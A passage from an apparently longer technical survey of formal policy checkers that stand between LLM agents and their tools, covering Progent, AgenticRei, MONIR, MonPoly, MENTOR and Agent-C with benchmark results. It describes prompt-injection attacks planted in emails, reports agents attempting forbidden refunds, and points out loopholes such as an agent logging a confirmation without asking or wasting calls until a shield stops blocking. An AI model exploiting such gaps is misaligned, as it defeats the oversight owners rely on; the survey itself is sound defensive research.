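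OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules. Its coding rules, written after it saw a tenth of the cases, caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Its driving rules, written without examples, worked in five of the eight scenarios. One of its household rules banned all pouring, even to water a plant. The paper reports a figure of 95.56% for the household rules, but it is hard to interpret because the paper calls it precision in one place and the share of risky cases caught in another. Checking the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

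Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is stricter by default. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments. One example rule in the paper lets the agent send a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". The checker tries the forbid rules, then the allow rules, and blocks the call if none match. It can then end the run, ask the user, or return an explanation to the agent. The firm could approximate R1 by allowing transfers to a list of known accounts and asking the user about all others.

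A language model writes Progent's rules for each task from the user's request, and revises them as the agent learns more. Revision is risky, because a planted instruction in an email could persuade the model to add a permission. Shi and colleagues therefore compare the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas automatically. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

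A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

Progent applies narrowings automatically, and any other change needs approval.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user in these tests by approving every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial AgentDojo policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

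*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver can prove that an update adds no permissions, but not that the agent should have had its existing ones. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that steers the agent towards the attacker's product among several valid options.

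Progent also lets an organisation put fixed rules above those for a task. The task rules decide only if no fixed rule matches, so they can't lift the organisation's prohibitions. But they can allow some of the calls that the fixed rules don't mention, all of which the fixed rules alone would block. Shi and colleagues therefore can't be right that the two layers together never allow a call that the fixed rules alone would block. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design that has this property, because only the owner's policy can permit a call and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow what the owner permits.

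### A deontic supervisor for Pac-Man

The normative supervisor seems to be the most fully tested checker with a true deontic logic, and its tests took place in a video game. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced it in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and tested it at greater length in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). The player was a reinforcement learner, not a language model. It had learned by trial and error which moves earn the most points, and on each turn it chose from at most five actions: north, south, east, west and stop.

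In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. When the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and the player can eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues added an ethical rule against eating ghosts, which they called the vegan norm.

Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the list of possible moves. It translates these into facts for a theorem prover called SPINdle. Suppose a scared ghost is two cells north of Pac-Man. Both could enter the cell between them, so the supervisor counts a move north as eating the ghost. The relevant rules are

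⇒ O¬eat

scared ∧ in_north_range ∧ O¬eat ⇒ O¬north

where ⇒ marks a defeasible rule. The prover derives O¬north, so the supervisor removes "north" from the list. The learned policy then chooses the most profitable of the remaining moves.

Sometimes no move complies, for example when scared ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor. Even standing still could then end with Pac-Man eating one. In this case the supervisor takes each move in turn, adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, and runs the prover again. It gives the move a score:

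score = rules applied − rules defeated

The moves with the highest score count as the lesser evil, and the learned policy chooses among them.

This routine can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still, which has the same form as Forrester's puzzle about the gentle killer. They applied the rule to a recorded position in which every action broke the vegan norm. Moving east or west also broke the new rule, so the supervisor recommended only "stop".

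However, the score ignores how serious each norm is, so in an office, two missing log entries could count for more than one fraudulent payment. Joshi and colleagues mention a policy language, AOPL-P, that instead attaches penalties to violations. An agent that plans with it can weigh the penalties, and may deliberately break a rule when the stakes are high.

In the larger study, Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games under each set of norms. The table shows the results for a player that had learned to hunt ghosts.

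| Norms | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | 0 |

The vegan norm removed nearly all the violations and barely reduced the number of games won. The last two rows show the effect of norms that were too restrictive. The areas around the power pellets also contained food that Pac-Man needed to win, so a player that obeyed the final set of norms could never win. Banning only the power pellets left the game winnable, but the player had learned its strategy without the supervisor. When the supervisor blocked its highest-ranked move, the next-ranked option was sometimes to stand still. The blocked move could then remain the highest-ranked, keeping the player in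 place until a ghost ate it.

One set of norms banned eating ghosts but permitted Pac-Man, once it had eaten one, to eat any ghost for the rest of the game. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the plain ban. Violations also rose, even though the later ghosts didn't count as violations. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points had taught the player to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards for violations during training.

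In one failure from an early test, Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved into a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared just in time for Pac-Man to eat it. This wasn't a violation, because the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move and so the norm didn't apply.

The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average on a laptop, and the lesser-evil routine took 45.6. There were rarely more than 50 rules.

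The supervisor would be harder to use with a language model agent. A transfer can have any payee and any amount, so there is no short list of actions to filter. The supervisor could test one proposed call at a time, but it would need several candidates from the agent to find a lesser evil. It would also lack the game's perfect information, because a predicate such as "confirmed" is much harder to ground than Pac-Man's position.

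### A payment policy in AgenticRei

Joshi and colleagues designed the prototype AgenticRei for language model agents. It expresses norms in Rei, a policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (waivers that release an agent from a duty).

The checker intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent, and reduces it to a triple of subject, action and resource. It discards credentials from issuers that aren't trusted under the policy. RDFox, a reasoning engine, then compares the triple with the policy and returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit or default-deny. If the verdict is permit, the call runs and the checker adds the text of any duties attached to the verdict to the result that the agent reads. Otherwise the agent receives a message about the policy violation.

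Joshi and colleagues give an example from financial services, which in plain English contains these rules:

- The payments agent must not execute a high-value payment.
- The agent may execute a payment that the treasury authority has approved, but must then report it to FinCEN, the American financial crimes agency.
- The agent need not report a payment if the other party is legally exempt.
- The permission outranks the prohibition, and the waiver outranks the duty to report.

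Suppose the agent proposes to pay a supplier 250,000 dollars, and the checker classifies the payment as high-value. If the agent has no approval, only the prohibition applies and the checker blocks the call. If the agent presents a credential from the treasury authority, the permission applies too. It outranks the prohibition, so the payment goes through and the agent receives a duty to file a report. If the supplier is exempt, the payment goes through without the duty.

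The default-deny verdict covers requests that match no rule, as well as timeouts and internal errors. This is a safe default, but the policy must explicitly permit every harmless action. A real policy would need more rules than the published example, where the checker would block an ordinary payment without treasury approval because it matches no rule. A small payment with approval would go through, but would carry the duty to report because the permission has no condition on the amount. The 15-day deadline for the report appears only in a comment, so the engine can't reason about it.

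Priorities in Rei are statements about named pairs of rules, as in a defeasible rulebook, so the firm could keep R1 and R3 separate.

Rei also lets one norm cover a whole class of things. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a ban on reading protected health information. If someone has declared that treatment plans are a kind of protected health information, RDFox applies the ban to them without any change to the policy. A hospital that introduces a new kind of record therefore only has to classify it.

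This makes the classification as important as the policy, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) shows. Lee and Lee studied a system in which organisations share data under machine-readable agreements, and made 90 edits to one agreement and the classifications it relied on. Six edits only reclassified a field, and all six changed what the system authorised. A tool that looked for risky changes in the policy text flagged none of them.

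In the payment example, a programmer could raise the threshold for high-value payments without editing the policy. The policy contains no amount, because the program that extracts the triple labels each payment as high-value or not. AgenticRei's log identifies the policy version by a hash of its source files, so the hash would stay the same. The agent's authority could therefore grow unnoticed, which Joshi and colleagues argue can't happen under such a policy because raising the threshold would be a policy change that leaves a record. To prevent this, the firm would have to control changes to the extraction program as strictly as changes to the rules.

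On a single machine, each AgenticRei decision took under 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between programs. Joshi and colleagues measured neither a detection rate nor a benign firing rate. They regard AgentDojo and similar benchmarks as tests of how well a model's reasoning resists manipulation, which AgenticRei doesn't try to improve. But Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how often attacks succeed when a checker stands between the agent and its tools, and the same test could be run on AgenticRei. The prototype also only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with a trusted list but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so it would accept a forged credential that named the right issuer.

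### Issuing a duty and fulfilling it

When a payment creates a duty to file a report, AgenticRei registers that duty before the agent sees the payment's result, so a manipulated agent can't prevent it. The checker can't make the agent file the report. It can only track the deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it.

A program can carry out some duties without relying on the agent. Lee and Lee compared two ways of enforcing a duty to protect certain data fields. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated the duty, and in none when a program first applied the duty to the tool's output. However, the program covered only the named fields, and in all seven cases where a protected value appeared elsewhere, it reached the model.

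A checker could fulfil R2 in the same way, by sending finance the notice once the trace shows an unconfirmed transfer. AgentSpec's option to run another action would be enough for this. Duties that call for judgement, such as explaining a mistake to a customer, still depend on the agent.

The checker needs evidence that the agent has complied with these duties. Joshi and colleagues propose that the recipient issue a digitally signed receipt, which the checker stores with the duty. A receipt from FinCEN would prove that the agent had filed a report, though not that the report was accurate.

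R2 raises another difficulty because every duty in the policies that Joshi and colleagues present is attached to a permission. The firm would therefore have to permit unconfirmed transfers to attach the duty to notify finance.

### Keeping violations and exemptions apart

MONIR handles R2 better. Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, designed it to check products against technical standards, often before all the evidence is in. The firm's rules could look like this:

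r1: transfer ∧ new ⇒ O(confirmed)

r2: state(violated, r1) ⇒ O(notified)

r3: ordered ⇒ exempt(r1)

MONIR records evidence for and against each fact separately, so a fact may have evidence on one side, both or neither. Suppose the records show that the Harlow payment went out and that the user did not confirm it. Then r1 is violated, which triggers r2. If there is no evidence about a notice, the status of r2 is "unknown", and the overall report is both "noncompliant" and "undetermined". When evidence of the notice arrives, r2 counts as fulfilled, but the violation of r1 stays on record. If the finance officer ordered the payment, r3 exempts it from r1, so there is no violation and no duty to notify.

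In the answer set program by Gupta and colleagues, a duty stopped applying once the agent violated it. MONIR rejects any rulebook in which violating a rule exempts the agent from it, because MONIR must determine all exemptions to a rule before it tests for violations.

By default, MONIR reports a case as "undetermined" instead of "compliant" when the agent obeys r1. It has no evidence that r1 was violated, but it doesn't treat this as evidence that r1 was not violated, so it leaves r2 "pending". To fix this, the firm would have to add a factual condition to r2 or change how the reports work.

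MONIR is fast when the evidence is fixed. When some evidence is missing, deciding whether any way of filling it in would reveal a violation is NP-complete, so it can be slow. Yang and colleagues describe no tests on agents.

They also stress that O and F in MONIR are labels that rules attach to their outputs, not logical operators. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) does use logical operators, along with axiom D. It describes a program that learns from law-abiding drivers at a pedestrian crossing which moves an unstated norm permits. The permitted moves serve as ideal worlds. Axiom D ensures that there is at least one, because if there were none, every statement would be obligatory. The program checks whether other drivers obey the norm, but it does not intercept an agent's actions.

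### Can plain rules do the same?

Joshi and colleagues argue that duties, principled priorities and class hierarchies are structurally inexpressible in engines that only allow or deny. If this is about the verdicts, it is too strong. Rego rules can return structured values as well as a yes or no, so the payment policy could look like this:

```
allow if input.high_value == false
allow if input.treasury_approved == true
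duties contains "file report" if {
    input.high_value == true
    input.treasury_approved == true
    input.exempt_payee == false
}
```

This gives the right verdict and duty in each of the three high-value cases above and permits ordinary payments. Another program would have to read the list of duties and track the deadlines, as in AgenticRei, which leaves that job to a component outside its reasoning engine. Cedar can also express class hierarchies. Its `in` operator follows chains of group membership, so a ban on reading anything in a "health information" group can cover treatment plans. The program by Gupta and colleagues is further evidence that ordinary rules can imitate deontic operators.

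Joshi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a policy author can write an extra rule that checks whether a duty has been done and chain it to the permission by hand, but they call this a workaround. Their argument is stronger when applied to maintenance, because the Rego version, like the temporal formulas for the Privacy Act, contains no prohibition and no statement that one rule outranks another. If a regulator later banned payments to a certain country even with treasury approval, someone could add the ban to the Rei policy and give it priority. In the Rego version, they would have to revise every `allow` rule the ban affects or restructure the rules.

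Simple rules, however, are easier to check by machine. Progent can compare two policies automatically because its rules are plain conditions on a call's arguments. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei still lacks tools to test a policy for conflicts before anyone uses it. They also say that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic. A firm with no one who can read the policies would benefit little from their being easier to amend.

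Joshi and colleagues support their claim with worked examples, so it is unclear how much a firm would gain from an engine with deontic rules. A fair test would be to give policy authors the same rulebook in Rei and in Rego, ask them to make a series of amendments, and count the errors.

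## Engines that check the order and timing of actions

The Cedar and Rego versions of R1 depend on whether the user has confirmed the transfer, which another program has to determine by searching the run's history. A temporal engine tracks that history without another program, so its rules can refer directly to earlier and later events. But temporal logic has no operators for permissions or waivers, so the firm still has to write R3 into the conditions of R1.

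### Four temporal operators

A temporal formula is true or false at each position in the trace. The office rules need the LTL operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"), along with two more.

- ONCE *a*: *a* holds now or held at some earlier position.
- *a* W *b* ("weak until"): *a* holds at every position before the first one where *b* holds. If *b* never holds, *a* must hold to the end.

R1, including its exemption, becomes

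G(transfer ∧ new → ONCE(confirmed ∨ ordered))

Whenever the agent makes a transfer to a new payee, the trace must already contain the user's confirmation or the finance officer's order. Weak until expresses the same rule:

¬(transfer ∧ new) W (confirmed ∨ ordered)

This version doesn't require anyone ever to confirm. If the user never answers, the agent complies by never paying.

For R2, let *u* stand for an unconfirmed transfer, transfer ∧ new ∧ ¬ONCE(confirmed ∨ ordered). The rule is then

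G(*u* → F notify) ∧ G(notify → ONCE *u*)

The left half requires the agent to notify finance, and the right half forbids needless notices. An agent that pays without asking and then notifies finance violates R1 and satisfies R2, without contradiction.

Like the earlier LTL formulas for the office, these set no time limit. They also don't mention the payee, so once the user has confirmed the payment to Harlow, the agent could pay anyone.

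### Updating the verdict call by call

A monitor doesn't have to reread the whole trace at each call. For ONCE *a*, it stores a single bit and updates it at each event:

new bit = old bit ∨ (*a* holds now)

In the Harlow example, the bit records whether anyone has confirmed or ordered the payment.

| Event | Bit | Verdict on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the inbox | 0 | no violation |
| The agent looks up past transactions | 0 | no violation |
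| The agent proposes the transfer | 0 | violation if the call runs, so the shield blocks it |
| The user confirms | 1 | no violation |
| The agent proposes the transfer again | 1 | no violation, so the call runs |

If the monitor recorded the blocked call as a transfer, it would treat R1 as violated for the rest of the run and require a notice to finance. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* by testing each proposed call on a copy of the recorded state and updating the real state only if the call is allowed.

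For F, the monitor keeps a list of events that must still occur in the run. An unconfirmed transfer adds "notify finance" to the list, and a notice removes it. If the run ends with the item still on the list, the agent has violated R2. Before then, the monitor can only report that the duty is open. Some monitors therefore separate final verdicts from provisional ones. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use four such values, so that a component's uncertain output cannot produce a definite refusal.

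### Payees and time windows

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) fixes both weaknesses in the office formulas. Its formulas can contain variables for things such as payees and amounts ("first-order"), and its temporal operators can have time limits ("metric").

MonPoly is a monitor for this logic. It reads a log with timestamps and a formula that describes a violation, and it reports every entry where the formula is true. For R1, the formula could be

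```
transfer(p,a) AND new(p)
  AND NOT (ONCE confirmed(p,a))
  AND NOT (ONCE ordered(p,a))
```

The monitor now needs a table of the payments the user has confirmed instead of a single bit. When the agent proposes to send 1,840 euros to Harlow, the monitor checks the table for that payee and amount, so a confirmation for another supplier doesn't count.

MonPoly accepts only formulas that it can answer with a finite list. On its own, `NOT confirmed(p,a)` would be true of infinitely many possible payments. The formula for R1 avoids this problem because the monitor only has to consider payments that appear as transfers in the log.

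Kekatos and colleagues show why variables matter with two AgentDojo runs. In both, the agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the lookup returns the payee's account number as one the user has dealt with before. In the other run, the number appears only in an email that an attacker planted. A rule about transfers in general can't tell the runs apart, but this formula is true only of the attack:

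```
transfer(p) AND NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))
```

ONCE never expires, so a confirmation from last year would be as good as one from this morning. A time window fixes this. One of the rules that Kekatos and colleagues test allows an agent to export data only if someone consented within the past 24 hours. The violation formula is

```
export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))
```

They ran it in MonPoly on a short log, with times in hours.

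| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | | |
| 12 | export | 12 hours | pass |
| 48 | export | 48 hours | violation |
| 50 | consent | | |
| 60 | export | 10 hours | pass |

All three exports make the same call on the same object, so the verdict depends only on the time since the latest consent. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the log themselves because AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record the order of calls but not their times. The example therefore shows what the language can express, but not how well rules about timing work on real agents.

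Another of their rules flags the third use of a device within six hours, so the monitor has to count, but ordinary past-time logic has no arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that even a cap on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period needs a special encoding or a richer language.

R2 needs a 24-hour limit and one more operator. *a* SINCE *b* means that *b* held at some point and *a* has held ever since. With `unconfirmed(p)` for an unconfirmed transfer to *p*, the violation formula is

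```
(NOT notified(p)) SINCE[24,*) unconfirmed(p)
```

The formula is true if an unconfirmed transfer went out at least 24 hours ago and finance has heard nothing since. If the agent pays Harlow at ten on Monday without asking, the formula becomes true at ten on Tuesday. But MonPoly evaluates formulas only at entries in the log, so the firm needs a clock that adds entries even if the agent does nothing on Tuesday.

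Timed rules also depend on how the log groups events. One tool call can make several facts true at once, as when a transfer creates a payment, a new payee and a changed balance. Some monitors advance their clock by one step per entry, so they would treat three separate entries as three successive moments. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues warn that this stretches every time window without producing an error, and they record all the effects of a call at a single time point.

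There is good evidence that these engines evaluate formulas correctly. When Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC recordings with MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu, all three reported the same 347 violations. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu is an independent monitor that uses a different method.

### What blocking can and cannot enforce

Even a perfect monitor may be unable to enforce a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a violation. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run can break only at some definite step that nothing later can repair. More precisely, if a run σ breaks the rule, there is a number *i* such that

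σ[..*i*] τ breaks the rule for every continuation τ

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ. R1 is a safety property, because once an unconfirmed payment has gone out, no later event can make it confirmed. Without its deadline, the duty in R2 is not a safety property, because the agent could always still send the notice.

Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can choose to do nothing.

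Most shields for agents block a single call instead of halting the program, and they tell the agent why so that it can try something else. Schneider also considered this variation and found that it does not let a monitor enforce any more rules.

A deadline turns a duty into a safety property, since the violation then happens at a definite moment. But the monitor still can't prevent it if the deadline is in hours, because it can't stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They compare two rules:

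- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this, because it can block logins until enough time has passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor that can only block cannot enforce this, because the event that completes the violation is a clock tick.

R2 has the same form as the rule about deliveries, so a shield that only blocks calls can't enforce it.

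Schneider notes that a deadline becomes enforceable if it is measured in program steps instead of seconds. The firm could require the notice to be the agent's next call after an unconfirmed transfer. A shield could then block every other call until the agent sends the notice. This doesn't guarantee that finance hears about the payment, because an agent that makes no more calls never breaks the rule.

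A monitor can enforce more rules if it can add actions of its own. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved that monitors that insert and suppress actions can enforce every reasonable safety property and some duties that no halting monitor can. In the office, such a monitor could send finance a standard notice itself. This works only for duties that a program can carry out without the agent's judgement.

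Ligatti and colleagues also set two conditions for effective enforcement. The monitor must be sound, meaning that every run it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves the substance of compliant runs unchanged. Without transparency, a shield could enforce R1 perfectly by blocking every call.

A shield for a language model agent can also refuse to let a run end while a duty is open, provided it controls the step that ends the run. That step is usually explicit, such as a call to a tool named `done` or a final message to the user. The duty can still go undone if the agent runs out of time or wastes its remaining calls.

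### MENTOR's decision engine

MENTOR (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a shield for agents that follow office manuals, works this way. In the paper's example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual contains three rules.

- P1: Check the distance before any booking.
- P2: Do not book flights for distances below 500 km.
- P3: Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

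Language models translate the manual into formal rules once, before the agent starts work. With *r* for a route, P1 and P2 become

¬(book_train(*r*) ∨ book_flight(*r*)) W check_distance(*r*)

G(distance_small(*r*) → G¬book_flight(*r*))

The user's request adds a duty, which only a successful booking fulfils:

F(train_booked(*r*) ∨ flight_booked(*r*))

MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book Toronto–Montreal.

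The next step turns the formulas into a game in which the agent moves by choosing a tool and the environment moves by returning a result. Each position in the game represents what the formulas still require from the rest of the run. At the start, for instance, the agent still has to check the distance and make a booking. If the check returns a distance below 500 km, the next position also forbids flights. Many histories lead to the same position, so a finite graph can represent the game.

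An algorithm then examines the graph and marks the tools at each of the agent's positions. A tool is unsafe if using it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and progressing if using it brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent may freely use tools that are neither.

The game lets MENTOR look ahead. Suppose a firm requires its agent to archive a contract in a folder and forbids any change to the folder once the agent has locked it. Locking the folder first breaks neither rule, so a monitor that checked only for broken rules would allow it. But the agent could then never archive the contract without breaking the second rule. The algorithm would mark the lock as unsafe until the contract was in the folder.

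The graph covers tools and their results but not every possible argument, since an argument can be any string or number. For P3, MENTOR therefore uses Z3, an SMT solver like the one that compares policies in Progent. The constraint on a flight booking is

class = business → business_allowed

where business_allowed is true only if the record shows both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. Besides rejecting bad arguments, the solver can find values that satisfy the constraint.

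The trip to Chicago then goes as follows.

1. The agent twice tries to book before checking the distance. P1 makes every booking unsafe, so MENTOR blocks both calls and suggests a distance check.
2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km. A labeler, which is a language model that turns text into predicate values, reads the result and reports that it is not below 500 km. The engine moves to a position where booking a flight is progressing.
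3. The agent proposes a business-class flight. The choice of tool is fine, but the solver rejects the class because nobody gave an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.
4. The agent books the economy flight. The airline's confirmation fulfils the duty, and the agent may call `done`.

If the agent had called `done` after checking the distance, MENTOR would have rejected the call and listed the booking as an open duty. A failed booking doesn't fulfil the duty either. If every flight and train were full, the agent would be unable to finish unless the manual let it give up under some condition and the formula included that condition as an alternative.

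MENTOR stops refusing after a set number of calls so that agents don't get stuck forever. In one group of tests, agents could make up to 40 calls and MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after 25, so an agent that wasted its first 25 calls could end the run without fulfilling the duty. The same engine could make an agent notify finance before it finished, which would cover R2 in any run shorter than 24 hours. It could not enforce the 24-hour limit itself, because its formulas refer only to the order of events.

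### Prompt shield and token shield

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. One is the prompt shield, which adds text to the result that the agent reads after each call. If MENTOR has blocked the call, the text quotes the relevant rule from the manual and gives a call that would be allowed. If the call has run but a duty is still open, the text lists the duty and suggests a call that would make progress on it. The prompt shield works with any model, but it relies on the agent to follow the advice, and small models sometimes repeat the blocked call.

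The token shield acts while the model is still writing. A language model writes a tool call one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The token shield changes those probabilities:

- If a token can lead only to unsafe calls, its probability becomes 0.
- If a token leads towards a progressing call, the shield adds η*b* to its probability.
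- All other tokens keep their probability.

The shield then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. η was 0.5 in the tests. The counter *b* starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make the progressing call.

Suppose the first token of `book_flight` has a probability of 0.1, and the shield boosts only that token and rules nothing out. Boosting raises the token's probability to 0.6 and the total to 1.5, so the token's probability after rescaling is 0.4. If the agent makes some other call, *b* rises to 2, and the same token would have a probability of 0.55 next time. The agent can still do other things, but the pressure to make progress grows.

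The model writes a tool's name before its arguments, so the shield can rule out a name only if every call to that tool is unsafe. It can't rule out `book_flight` just because business class is forbidden. It also constrains each argument separately, so the model can still combine acceptable values into an unacceptable call. MENTOR therefore still checks the finished call and returns the same advice as the prompt shield.

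The token shield needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies that host proprietary models seldom provide in full. It also has to match each model's exact tool-call format, and a mismatch can garble the model's output.

### Agent-C's rules and generation method

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also intervenes while the model writes but uses a solver for the temporal rules as well as the arguments. Agent-C's rule language has five basic forms.

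- `Forall`: every call to a tool satisfies a condition.
- `Exists`: the run contains a call that satisfies a condition.
- `Before`: certain calls require an earlier call of another kind.
- `After`: certain calls require a later call of another kind.
- `Seq`: the run contains two calls in a given order.

Rules can also look up facts in the tools' databases through `state`. R1 could look like this:

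```
Before(transfer(payee=p, amount=a),
       state(new(p)) == true && state(ordered(p, a)) == false,
       action_confirmed(payee=q, amount=b),
       p == q && a == b)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, with numbered steps in place of temporal operators. In outline, the result is

∀*t* [transfer at *t* to a new payee, with no order → ∃*t*′ < *t* (confirmation at *t*′ of the same payee and amount)]

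When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses Z3 to check whether the record and the rules can both be true. Because the rest of the run is still open, this checks whether any continuation would comply. If the agent tries to pay Harlow without confirmation, Agent-C rejects the call because no later action can supply the missing prior confirmation. It also rejects the call if Z3 fails to reach an answer. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a similar monitor that reduces each decision to one solver query. If there is a violation, the monitor can use the solver's answer to identify which call broke the rule.

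With open-weight models, whose probabilities are accessible, Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and lets the model write another. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it. If the call fails, the model starts again from the tool's name. With models available only through a company's API, Agent-C has to discard the whole reply and prompt the model again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error that the model can read on its next turn.

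With the piecemeal method, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 359 tokens per invocation on retail tasks, compared with 600 when Agent-C had to prompt it again. It also completed 42.1% of the tasks instead of 36.5%.

Agent-C treats unfinished duties less strictly than MENTOR. If the agent writes its final message while an `After` rule still requires a call, Agent-C ends the run and marks it as an error. Agent-C's proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

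### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on Tau-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They used three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With Agent-C, every model scored 100% for conformance, the share of runs that followed the policy. The table shows the scores for ordinary tasks, where a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy.

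| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

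Agent-C roughly doubled the success rate of Qwen3-32B, but the stronger models gained less than five percentage points. Part of any gain comes from the scoring, because a completed task with a violation counts as a failure. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had a success rate of 38.7%, slightly better than Agent-C, but it let violations through in about a fifth of the runs. Agent-C also slowed the agent. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a checker.

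Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 hostile cases, half retail and half airline, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund even though its prompt contained the rule against it, and it carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail cases and 11.8% of the airline cases. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request. This result adds little to the conformance score, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so harm is zero by definition when conformance is 100%.

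Conformance is measured against formal rules, which Kamath and colleagues translated by hand from Tau-bench's policy documents into Agent-C's language. They had Agent-C enforce these rules, then analysed the traces. They had also proved that runs that end normally satisfy the rules. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the software works as designed, but not that the rules match the documents.

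The refund rule shows how the two can differ. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal condition that Kamath and colleagues give for it is

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The right-hand side accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy this condition, so only another rule or the refund tool could stop it.

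Checks for user confirmation have a similar weakness. Tau-bench has no tool that records confirmations, so Kamath and colleagues added one called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the user's approval. The solver can verify that this call came before the transfer but not that the user agreed, so an agent that called `action_confirmed` without asking would still satisfy the rule.

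## Turning written policy into formal rules

The gift-card loophole in Agent-C's refund rule arose during formalisation, the step in which people turn a sentence of policy into a formula. Mistakes at this step are hard to notice later, because the checker enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one.

### What R1 leaves open

R1 reads: "The agent must not transfer money to a new payee unless the user has confirmed the payee and the amount." Leaving R3 aside, a natural translation is

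G(transfer(*p*, *a*) ∧ new(*p*) → ONCE confirmed(*p*, *a*))

Several words in the sentence would also allow a different formula.

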